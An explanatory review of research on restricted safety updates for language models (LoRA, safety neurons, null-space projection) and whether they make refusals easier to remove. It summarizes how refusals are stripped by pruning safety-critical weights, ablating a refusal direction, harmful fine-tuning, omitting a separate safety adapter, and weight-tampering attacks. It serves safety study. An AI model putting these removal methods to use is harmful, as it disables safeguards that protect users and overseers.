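# Does Confining Safety Training to a Few Weights Make Safety Easier to Remove?

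## What does it mean to confine safety training to a few weights?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. It usually adjusts all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Some researchers instead let the training change only a small part of the model, because a model often gets worse at other things, such as mathematics, as it learns to refuse, and a smaller change should do less damage. Researchers have not settled whether refusal learned this way is also easier to lose afterwards.

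### Weights, neurons and refusal training

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies these lists by matrices, whose entries are the weights. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's list, so the list is a running total across the layers.

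The feed-forward part expands the list into a longer one and then compresses it again. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls each entry of the longer list a neuron. A neuron's value for a given text is its activation. Other papers define the word differently. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole row or column of a weight matrix, while *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single entry in the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 neurons if each row counts as one and nearly 17 million if each entry does, so "1% of neurons" can mean very different things in two papers.

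Neurons are called safety neurons if silencing them makes a model refuse less but leaves most of its other abilities intact. Researchers disagree on how to find them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons found by ablation-based methods, such as Wei and colleagues' method, had little effect in its own causal test.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output. The gradient of that loss gives the direction in which to move each weight, and training consists of many small steps that way. In refusal training the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, usually alongside harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss for one refusal, in the form that Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, use, comes to

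L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the refusal, and p is the probability the model gives to that token after the ones before it. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable.

Safety training can also use preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, or reinforcement learning with a reward for safe behaviour (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*). For any of these methods, the safety update is the new weights minus the old ones.

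### What refusal training can cost

Researchers usually call the damage the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it to Askell and colleagues (2021). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

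Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, on 1,000 harmful questions with short, direct refusals. The model went from giving harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. When the refusals included long written-out reasoning, average accuracy fell only to 56.31%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions.

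Some of this loss may occur because the model stops answering questions, rather than because it loses knowledge. When Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety examples alone, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 54.48 to 9.34. Guessing among four options would score about 25. A score far below that suggests the model had mostly stopped picking an option, and Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data preserves more of the model's ability, but in their experiments it also improved safety less.

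The explanation most relevant to restricted updates is interference, in which a training step that makes refusal more likely also changes weights that other abilities depend on. Sun and colleagues treat interference as one important cause, alongside the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity. Restricting the update can only reduce the part of the tax that comes from interference. Researchers are still working on the rest. *SAVeR²* (2026), for instance, tries to avoid the tax on reasoning through the choice of training examples and rewards.

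### Ways of restricting the update

The best-known restriction is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to save memory and storage when adapting very large models, with no connection to safety. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer computes Wx + B(Ax): multiplying by A boils the input down to r numbers, and multiplying by B spreads those r numbers back over all d outputs. The rank is thus the number of independent directions in which the update can act. Training starts with B at zero, so the model begins unchanged, and only A and B move. Afterwards the developer can add BA into W once and for all, which leaves a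 model of the same size and speed as before. (Many implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which does not affect the rank.)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 values and A holds another 65,536, so training adjusts 131,072 values, or 0.78% of the original number. Training still generally changes every weight in the matrix, because the product BA is also 4,096 by 4,096 and generally has no zero entries. "A few weights" therefore describes LoRA only loosely, since LoRA limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change.

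The case for using LoRA in safety training rests on results from *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse, the change in most layers had a stable rank (roughly, an effective number of directions) of about 40 to 100. But rank-1 adapters taught the model to refuse about as well, with much less harm to its reasoning. They infer that full-parameter training makes many changes that refusal does not need, and that these extra changes disturb the rest of the model.

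A second family of methods trains only selected neurons. SN-Tune, from Zhao and colleagues, finds neurons that matter for processing every query in a harmful set. It then fine-tunes only those neurons on 50 examples of refusal by setting the gradients of all other neurons to zero. NeST, from Behrouzi and colleagues, trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to find feed-forward neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains a single update shared by every neuron in a group. On average, NeST trains 0.4 million parameters, less than one five-thousandth as many as full-parameter training.

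Restricting training by layer is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-1 adapters into only 16 of the 48 layers of their 14-billion-parameter model and found that layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than an earlier or later block of the same size. Within those layers they adapted just one of the three feed-forward matrices, so their best small configuration is restricted by rank, layer and matrix. *SafeNexus* (2026) instead combines a LoRA update with a mask that limits it to selected safety neurons.

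The remaining approach picks directions according to what the update must leave alone. Sun and colleagues compute gradients on small samples of general tasks such as reasoning and coding, and treat the directions these span as off limits. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions and g is the gradient for safety, each training step uses

g − U(Uᵀg)

which is g with its off-limits part taken out. To a first approximation, a small step along what remains leaves performance on the sampled tasks unchanged. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, work with the inputs to a layer instead. They collect the inputs that general tasks produce as the columns of a matrix K and require the safety update Δ to satisfy ΔK = 0. Then

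(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly as it was. In practice the equality is approximate, because real data rarely leave any direction completely unused and Niu and colleagues have to set a threshold below which a direction counts as free. The guarantee also covers only inputs that resemble the sample.

These projection methods are a borderline case of confining training to a few weights. Sun and colleagues forbid only as many directions as they have reference tasks, a handful out of billions, and the update can still change every weight in the model. Restrictions differ so much that "restricted" updates may not all behave alike.

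An unrestricted update doesn't have to change every weight either. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, although training could have changed any of them. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed most of the weights. From here on, "restricted update" means an update that the developer limited in advance.

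### How a model loses its refusals

Later fine-tuning is the most common way to weaken or remove safety training. A company that adapts a safe model to its own work may accidentally weaken its refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful (this is called benign fine-tuning). Harmful data act far faster, and a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) confirm for six models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*.

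Pruning means setting chosen weights or neurons to zero. Engineers use it to make models smaller and faster, but someone with access to the weights can also use it on the weights or neurons responsible for refusal. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the model's computation to see what depends on it. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reports that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely disables refusal, and that adding the same direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes how fully one direction explains refusal. It finds different directions for different kinds of refusal, and some components of refusal that survive ablation.

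Pruning and ablation require access to a model's internals. Anyone can get this access with an open-weight model, but hosted services normally don't provide it. Later fine-tuning is possible with open-weight models, and also with hosted models if the operator sells it as a service.

Researchers mostly measure the loss of safety by how much an intervention raises the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. ASR depends a good deal on how responses are scored. Wei and colleagues count any response that lacks the typical phrases of a refusal, so rambling nonsense would count as a successful attack. Others have a second model judge whether the response is harmful. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses both ways, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 of them, more than one in ten. In 92% of these disagreements, the response contained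 no recognizable refusal but the judging model rated it safe. Small differences in ASR between papers with different scoring rules therefore mean little.

ASR also has to be reported with a measure of general ability, because damaging enough of any network will stop it from doing everything, including refusing. There is reason to think an intervention hit something specific to safety only if refusal collapses while ordinary skills survive.

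### Restriction, concentration and later protection

Discussions of whether narrow safety training is fragile tend to run three matters together.

A restricted safety update is one in which the developer limited what could change while the model was learning to refuse. Concentration is the degree to which the finished model's refusals depend on a small set of neurons, weights or directions. A restriction on later fine-tuning limits what somebody may change afterwards, for example when a provider freezes certain layers before customers train the model on their own data. Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing as a defence and found that it can help when a few harmful examples slip into the data by accident but fails against a determined attacker. Their result does not show whether the original safety training should have been narrow or broad.

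Restricting safety training to some of the weights is different from concentrating safety in a few of them, and either can happen without the other. Wei and colleagues found that refusal in the Llama-2 chat models depends on about 3% of the weights, even though the models had gone through extensive safety tuning of the usual kind. *NeuronGuard* (2026) suggests that this may happen because ordinary refusal training strengthens the neurons that already encode refusal, so safety stays where it was even though every weight is free to change. This is more a premise of its method than a finding, but it is plausible. The method of Xie and colleagues trains only the feed-forward weights, a mild restriction, but is designed to spread refusal over more neurons. During training, it switches off the neurons that contribute most to refusal, so that others have to take over.

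The arithmetic of LoRA makes the same point. Suppose the rank is 1. Then B is a single column b, A is a single row a, and the update changes the layer's output for an input x by

b(a·x)

The product a·x is a single number, and output i changes by that number times bᵢ, so every output changes unless its entry in b is zero. For example, if a = (1, 1), b = (2, −1, 3) and x = (1, 2), then a·x is 3 and the three outputs change by 6, −3 and 9. In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 values and can change the output of all 4,096 neurons in the layer. Pruning a few dozen of those neurons afterward removes only a small part of the update.

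An update that changes only a few weights can still have full rank. For example, changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of the matrix, but the update can have full rank. The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found in four models after reinforcement learning had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A method that limits the number of weights changed therefore need not limit the number of directions in the update.

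In the rank-1 case, however, a single number, a·x, controls the change in all the neurons. The update is spread across many neurons but confined to one direction, so it might hold up well against pruning and badly against the ablation of a direction. That prediction is too simple, because adapters usually sit in many matrices at once. Rank-1 adapters on all three feed-forward matrices of a 48-layer model make 144 separate changes, which may or may not work together along one shared direction. The finished model also uses both its old and new weights to refuse. One therefore has to measure the model itself to find out how concentrated its refusals are.

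### Two hypotheses

The worry about narrow safety training comes from an argument about models in general. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety may be brittle because it depends on so few weights. Xie and colleagues call the same condition a "single point of failure", and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) likewise attributes the ease with which pruning removes refusal to sparse safety mechanisms. Its remedy is to prune the important neurons step by step and retrain the model after each step, so that refusal comes to depend on a wider set. Applied to restricted updates, the argument is that training only a few components will make refusal depend on few components, and that disabling those components will disable refusal. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic of LoRA casts doubt on the first, although it looks stronger for methods like SN-Tune that train only a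 small set of neurons.

How much it matters that only a few neurons carry a model's refusals also depends on whether someone is trying to remove those refusals. Someone who prunes the model to get rid of them will search for these neurons, and the fewer there are, the easier the job. A company that fine-tunes the model on customer emails isn't looking for them, so it may disturb them or miss them entirely.

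The opposing hypothesis starts from that possibility and holds that safety is better protected when it is kept separate from other abilities. Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts refusal into a low-rank subspace largely orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions the original model uses most. If later training on mathematics or code mainly changes the weights and directions that mathematics and code already use, it should leave safety intact. On this view, full-parameter safety training mixes refusal into the weights that other abilities use, where any later training can overwrite it.

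Mou and colleagues observed that safety training did little harm to other abilities. The hypothesis needs the converse, that training other abilities does little harm to safety, but this doesn't follow. Even if the directions used for safety are at right angles to those used for other abilities, later training may not stay within the directions those abilities already use. A new task may well push the weights along the directions that refusal uses.

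The two camps also tend to assume different attackers. Behrouzi and colleagues design NeST for a hosted model that attackers can reach only through prompts, and they exclude people with access to the weights from their threat model. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can access the weights and prune them. A method could therefore do well against one kind of attacker and badly against the other.

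Zhao and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Silencing about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its average ASR from 4.2% to 87.2%, while silencing the same number at random raised it only to 6.0%. This fits the idea that safety held in a few weights is an easy target. They also built a variant of SN-Tune that trains only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons, the ones that general abilities rely on. After later fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the model's ASR was 26.0% with this separation and 41.0% without it. This fits the idea that keeping safety separate helps preserve it, though a good deal of safety was still lost at 26.0%. The silencing experiment used the released model, so it does not show that SN-Tune makes refusal easier to remove.

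## What do restricted safety updates preserve, and what do their tests leave out?

Most of the evidence for restricting a safety update concerns what the model can still do afterwards. In the most direct comparison, Mou and colleagues trained four chat models to refuse, once with LoRA and once with every weight free to change. Both runs used about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. The table gives some of their results, and each cell shows the original model, then full-parameter training, then LoRA. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreaks kept out of the training data, and MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

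| Model | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 / 0.05 / 7.80 | 70.43 / 67.22 / 69.47 | 71.2 / 60.4 / 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 / 0.05 / 0.45 | 54.48 / 9.34 / 53.49 | 45.8 / 32.6 / 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 / 0.00 / 7.15 | 56.81 / 6.25 / 53.36 | 10.0 / 0.4 / 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55 / 0.10 / 6.10 | 75.49 / 45.18 / 73.25 | 74.8 / 59.4 / 71.0 |

Full training nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by more than ten points. Needless refusals probably account for some of that drop. LoRA lowered the score by one point, but 7.80% of jailbreak attempts still succeeded.

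But the two methods did not reach the same level of safety, so perhaps a gentler version of full training would also have done little damage. Mou and colleagues tried one by mixing 12,000 ordinary examples into the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did worse than LoRA on both safety and math, with an ASR of 16.25% and a MATH-500 score of 61.4. Xue and Mirzasoleiman addressed the objection more thoroughly by testing their models after every pass through the training data. Full training made their three reasoning models safer only as their reasoning got worse, whereas LoRA produced versions that scored well on both safety and reasoning.

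NeST is narrower still, training only groups of safety neurons (0.44 million parameters on average). In the February 2026 version of their paper, Behrouzi and colleagues applied it to ten chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The average attack success rate on held-out WildJailbreak prompts fell from 44.5% to 4.36% with NeST, compared with 7.57% with rank-1 LoRA and 1.04% with full training. Results varied widely between models. NeST got Phi-4 down to 0.0% but left Qwen3-14B at 12.2%, compared with 2.8% for LoRA on the same model.

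NeST lowered average scores from 61.2% to 60.3% on grade-school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. These drops are fairly small, but Behrouzi and colleagues did not report the same scores for full training or LoRA, so their results don't show whether NeST preserves more ability than those methods. Narrowing the update further weakened safety. Average ASR rose to 11.2% when all the safety neurons in a layer had to share one update, and to 10.1% when only the most strongly responding neurons counted as safety neurons.

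Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn that LoRA's advantage may be specific to reasoning models. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and following instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mou and colleagues, who used only chat models, although those models were much larger and were tested differently.

*CLEAR* (2026) reports another exception. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about equally badly on grade-school mathematics after ordinary LoRA and after full training, scoring about 7 points lower in both cases than with CLEAR's own method. That experiment placed adapters in only two of the attention matrices, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman mainly adapted the feed-forward part, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. LoRA often preserves ability, but low rank alone does not guarantee it.

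### Why a low-rank update may do less damage

Mou and colleagues explain their result by the direction of the update. Any weight matrix can be written as

W = USVᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to them. Mou and colleagues took the top eight directions of the original matrix, V₀, and the top eight of the safety update, V_Δ, and computed

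V_ΔᵀV₀

Each entry of this 8 by 8 table is the cosine of the angle between one direction from each set: 0 means a right angle and 1 or −1 means the same line. They used the largest entry as their measure of overlap. In the matrices with the most overlap, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. If the overlap is close to zero, then an input x₀ that lies along the model's main directions gives

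(W + Δ)x₀ ≈ Wx₀

and the safety update hardly affects it.

Two other measurements fit this account. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, so it did not preserve ability simply by changing them less. It also shifted the model's activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, as a well-targeted safety update should.

LoRA's low overlap is less impressive than it looks, because it is close to what one would expect from directions unrelated to the model's main ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of these directions are lists of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Among the roughly 14,000 cosines in a comparison across the whole model, the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. Full training's overlap of 0.4 is the result that needs explaining. Eight directions are also only a small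 part of what a matrix does. A large weight matrix generally responds at least a little to almost every direction, so no update can avoid all the directions it responds to.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured the overlap in their 14-billion-parameter model. LoRA usually overlapped less than full training, but they describe the reduction as "sometimes small". They then removed the part of the LoRA update along the original matrix's top 64 directions, on both the input and output sides. The model became less safe, and they had to scale up the rest of the update to compensate. Some of the refusal training apparently used directions that the model already relied on, which weakens the case that LoRA stores safety somewhere separate.

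In their own theory, the number of directions matters more. They study a single matrix that already does an old task perfectly (reasoning, say) and then learns a new one (refusal). They assume that the inputs for the two tasks are at right angles. If full training runs to convergence, the matrix loses the old task completely. This happens because the refusal data contain a little noise along the old task's directions, and training reduces the resulting error by setting the old weights to zero.

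LoRA can't erase everything, because it has only r directions to work with. It uses as many as refusal needs, and any spare ones go to erasing the strongest directions of the old task. If refusal needs r₀ directions and r is at least that large, the error on the old task is at most about

C(r − r₀)/s

Here C is the error of a matrix that always outputs zero, and s is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. With three spare directions, the error is at most about 2.5% of C for a task with a stable rank of 118.5, and about 19% for one with a stable rank of 15.5. At a stable rank of 1.2, the limit is larger than C, so it guarantees nothing. Reasoning may well be spread over many directions, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer this from its complexity and did not measure it.

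In this model, the end point of full training depends only on the newest task, so later full training on a third task would erase refusal too, whether LoRA or full training had produced it. This is a reason to run the experiment, but not enough to predict the outcome, because real fine-tuning usually stops well before that end point.

### What the tests leave out

After safety training, these three groups varied the prompts and benchmarks, but none of them tried to weaken the models' safety by changing the weights.

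Mou and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of later training, since they trained some models in three successive rounds. But each round taught the model to refuse more kinds of jailbreak. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then to 21.70% and 14.55%, which shows that developers can keep adding safety with LoRA. The study didn't test what happens when a later round trains the model on something else.

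Xue and Mirzasoleiman asked their models harmful questions directly and treated even jailbreaks as "out of scope". Behrouzi and colleagues tested jailbreaks but not changes to the weights. They suggest that NeST may be harder to attack neuron by neuron because it spreads its update over groups of neurons, and that a developer could reapply it after later fine-tuning. Both ideas are plausible, but they tested neither. Some other restricted methods have been tested with weight changes. SN-Tune has been tested with pruning, and Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a variant of it on mathematics.

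| Work | What the researchers tested after safety training | Later fine-tuning on other tasks, pruning or ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | Jailbreaks, general ability, further refusal training | No |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Direct harmful questions, reasoning and coding | No |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | Jailbreaks, general ability | No |

It is tempting to treat the jailbreak results as a substitute. If a model holds up against thousands of hostile prompts, its refusals must surely be deeply rooted. But LoRA itself provides a counterexample. Suppose a developer has two copies of a model. In one, the safety update BA has been added into the weights, and in the other it sits in a separate file and the software adds it as the model runs. For any input x,

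(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

so the two copies give the same answers to every possible prompt, apart from rounding. Every jailbreak test will give them the same ASR. Yet in one of them, anybody who controls the software can remove the safety update by not loading a file. No prompt test, however large, could detect that difference.

A prompt changes the input x but not the weights. An attacker who can change the weights can also choose the prompt, so *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, calls this attacker strictly more powerful. The worst behaviour testers find with prompts alone is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible when the weights can also change.

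Testing a model only with prompts can make suppressed knowledge seem to be gone when attacks on the model's weights or activations can still recover much of it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose training had suppressed dangerous knowledge of biology in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The most successful method cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge from 0.70 to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt attacks raised accuracy only to 0.28, but the best of six attacks on the model's weights or activations raised it to 0.66.

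Suppressing knowledge is different from teaching refusal, so those figures do not apply directly to LoRA or NeST. Prompt tests may still give some indication of how well a model resists other attacks. For models with suppressed knowledge, Che and colleagues found that the success rates of some weight and activation attacks correlated with those of prompt attacks. They found no clear correlation among nine models trained to refuse, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

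*TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 models under many kinds of weight change, reports that even benign fine-tuning, whether full-parameter or LoRA, made them more harmful with little loss of ability. A company can therefore learn very little from a low jailbreak attack success rate about how fine-tuning on its own customer-service data will affect the model's safety.

### Safety adapters that can be left off

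LoRA updates are commonly distributed as a separate file, as in the example above. Mou and colleagues count this as an advantage and call their adapters "plug-and-play" safety patches. A developer can ship a small file instead of a whole new model and add another when new jailbreaks appear. But whoever runs the model can also leave the file out. For Qwen2.5-7B, that would bring WildJailbreak ASR back up from 7.80% to 40.05%. The model would still have some safety, because the original chat model did.

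Some methods need the adapter to stay separate. *CLEAR* computes

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

where h is the input to a layer, ΔW is the safety update and g is a number between 0 and 1. A small network reads the prompt and sets g close to 0 if the prompt looks harmless and close to 1 if it looks dangerous. Since g differs from prompt to prompt, the developer can't add ΔW into the weights once and for all. The arrangement worked well in tests: ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 32.3% to 0.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SafeRI* (2026) does something similar for models that read images as well as text, with a switch that turns the adapter on or off as the model writes.

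When g is 0, the model is identical to the original. These methods use this property to protect ordinary abilities, but it also means that someone who holds g at 0 removes only the safety update. By contrast, pruning and further fine-tuning can damage other abilities along with refusal.

Merging a safety adapter into the model's weights prevents users from simply leaving it off, but this helps little if the original weights are public, because anyone can download the model without the update. This is true regardless of the update's rank or how many neurons it changes. It is also true of full-parameter training, where the update is the difference between two sets of weights and a developer could ship it as a separate, very large file. The ease of leaving an adapter off therefore depends on how the developer distributed the model, and it shouldn't count as evidence that low-rank safety updates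 are fragile.

The original versions of all the models that Mou and colleagues trained were already public. Anyone who wanted to avoid the new refusals could have used those, so the choice between LoRA and full training would hardly have mattered to them. The choice could matter more when a developer releases only the finished model. It could also matter more when safety training is mixed with the training that made the model useful, because there may be no earlier version that has the skills but lacks the refusals. Someone would then have to find and undo the refusals in the finished weights, and how concentrated they are might affect how hard that is.

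The operator of a hosted service controls both the adapter and the switch, but selling access to fine-tuning weakens this protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through the provider's fine-tuning service. It adds that removal is far cheaper and irreversible once the weights are public.

A separate safety adapter could even help an operator keep the model safe. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the operator could reload the original adapter, which the customer's data has not changed. But the adapter was trained with the old weights, so it might work less well with the new ones.

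## Is safety concentrated even when all weights are trained?

Models can lose their refusals even when their safety training isn't restricted to a few weights. The Llama-2 chat models had ordinary safety tuning, yet Wei and colleagues traced their refusals to about 3% of the weights. This suggests that narrow training isn't the main reason models lose their refusals. The 3% figure measures something narrower than the share of a model that safety occupies, although people often cite it as that share.

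### Separating safety from ability

A model needs general ability to refuse. To turn down a request for five steps to commit fraud, it has to understand that the user wants a list, recognize that fraud is illegal, and write a sensible reply. So many of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so the model had stopped refusing because it had lost most of its general ability.

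Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They estimated each weight's importance once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then took the weights important for refusals and excluded those also important for ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining weights, less than 3% of the model, raised the ASR on plain harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing weights at random was far less selective, and accuracy fell below 0.5 once 10% were gone.

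They repeated the exercise with directions instead of single weights. They removed the directions that refusals rely on and that lie at right angles to the ones ordinary answers rely on. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough. In one run they removed only six directions. The model then answered 71% of plain harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed at 0.58. This is probably the paper's most convincing result, because the model lost its refusals without any measurable loss of ability.

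The 3% result is less clean because models near the 0.5 limit were noticeably worse. A model that scores 0.5 has lost more than a third of its lead over guessing. The matrices of Llama-2-7B also hold about 6.5 billion weights, so 3% is up to 190 million. Safety can therefore be "sparse" in the sense that Wei and colleagues use and still depend on hundreds of times more weights than a very narrow method like NeST trains.

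The 3% also excludes most of the weights that refusal shares with other abilities. Suppose 10% of a model's weights matter for refusal, and seven in ten of those also matter for ordinary answers. The procedure would then give 3%, although refusal depends on 10%. The figure measures the share of weights someone could remove to damage refusal and little else. It is the right measure of how exposed a model is to pruning, but a poor estimate of how much of the model takes part in refusing.

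Wei and colleagues compared the 5% of weights most important for safety with the 5% most important for ordinary instructions, and found less overlap in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. They found the same pattern when they compared directions instead of individual weights.

All these results come from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. Wei and colleagues explain that few strongly safety-tuned models were public at the time, and that models trained on other data or in other ways might behave differently. Still, one well-trained model family is enough to show that refusals can be easy to remove even when safety training isn't confined to a few weights.

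### Freezing the safety weights

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, freezing those weights should protect it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that mattered most for safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuning the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the ASR on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning.

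| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when there were only ten examples but barely mattered with 100, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Freezing that many weights also takes away much of the freedom that makes fine-tuning useful to the developer.

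Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may open new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A small example shows how this can happen without any change to the frozen weights. Suppose the model refuses when the score

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

is above 1. At first w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 and both inputs are 1, so r = 2 and the model refuses. Refusal depends entirely on w₁, and a search for safety weights would find w₁ and ignore w₂. Now freeze w₁ and continue training. If w₂ moves to −2, then r = 0 and the model complies. It also complies if an earlier layer changes so that x₁ drops to 0.

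Training can therefore remove refusal without changing the weights that refusal currently depends on. This counts against a simple version of the idea that safety lasts longer when it is stored separately. Even if a developer could put refusal into a few known weights and keep them fixed, later training could still cancel their effect by changing other weights.

Wei and colleagues froze the safety weights, so fine-tuning could only remove safety by changing other weights. They did not report which weight changes caused the damage when nothing was frozen, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the safety weights or mostly changes others.

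### Neurons that can put safety back

Removing weights shows which ones a model needs in order to refuse. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the smallest set of neurons that could make an unsafe model behave safely. They studied feed-forward neurons, as in NeST.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on conversations, then made a safer copy of each by preference optimization. To find candidate neurons, they ran both versions of each model on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between them. Most neurons hardly changed. In Llama-2, only 876 of 341,248 neurons differed by more than 0.1 on their measure.

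A neuron that changes during safety training may have no influence on safety, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the chosen neurons affect it. For each new token, they ran the safer copy on the text so far and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They wrote those values into the less safe copy, left its other neurons alone, and added the token it produced to the text. If the resulting answers are about as safe as the safer copy's own, the chosen neurons are enough to account for the difference in safety between the two copies.

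They scored answers with a separate model that gives each one a cost, where lower means safer. The share of the safety gain that the copied neurons restore is

C = (cost after copying − cost before) / (cost of the safer model − cost before)

On one set of harmful questions, the fine-tuned Llama-2 had an average cost of −2.4, and safety training lowered it to −11.8. Copying the 20,000 neurons that had changed most into the fine-tuned model lowered it to −12.0, so C is 9.6/9.4, or about 102%. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, and the same number is 4.4% of those in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

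This is the source of the claim that about 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of safety. That figure is right for the best cases but a little high overall, though the effect is still large for so few neurons. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the same calculation gives 81% for Llama-2 and 71% for Gemma. The later version of the work, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, adds a fourth model. The 16 results for fine-tuned models in that version range from 68% to 101% and average about 83%.

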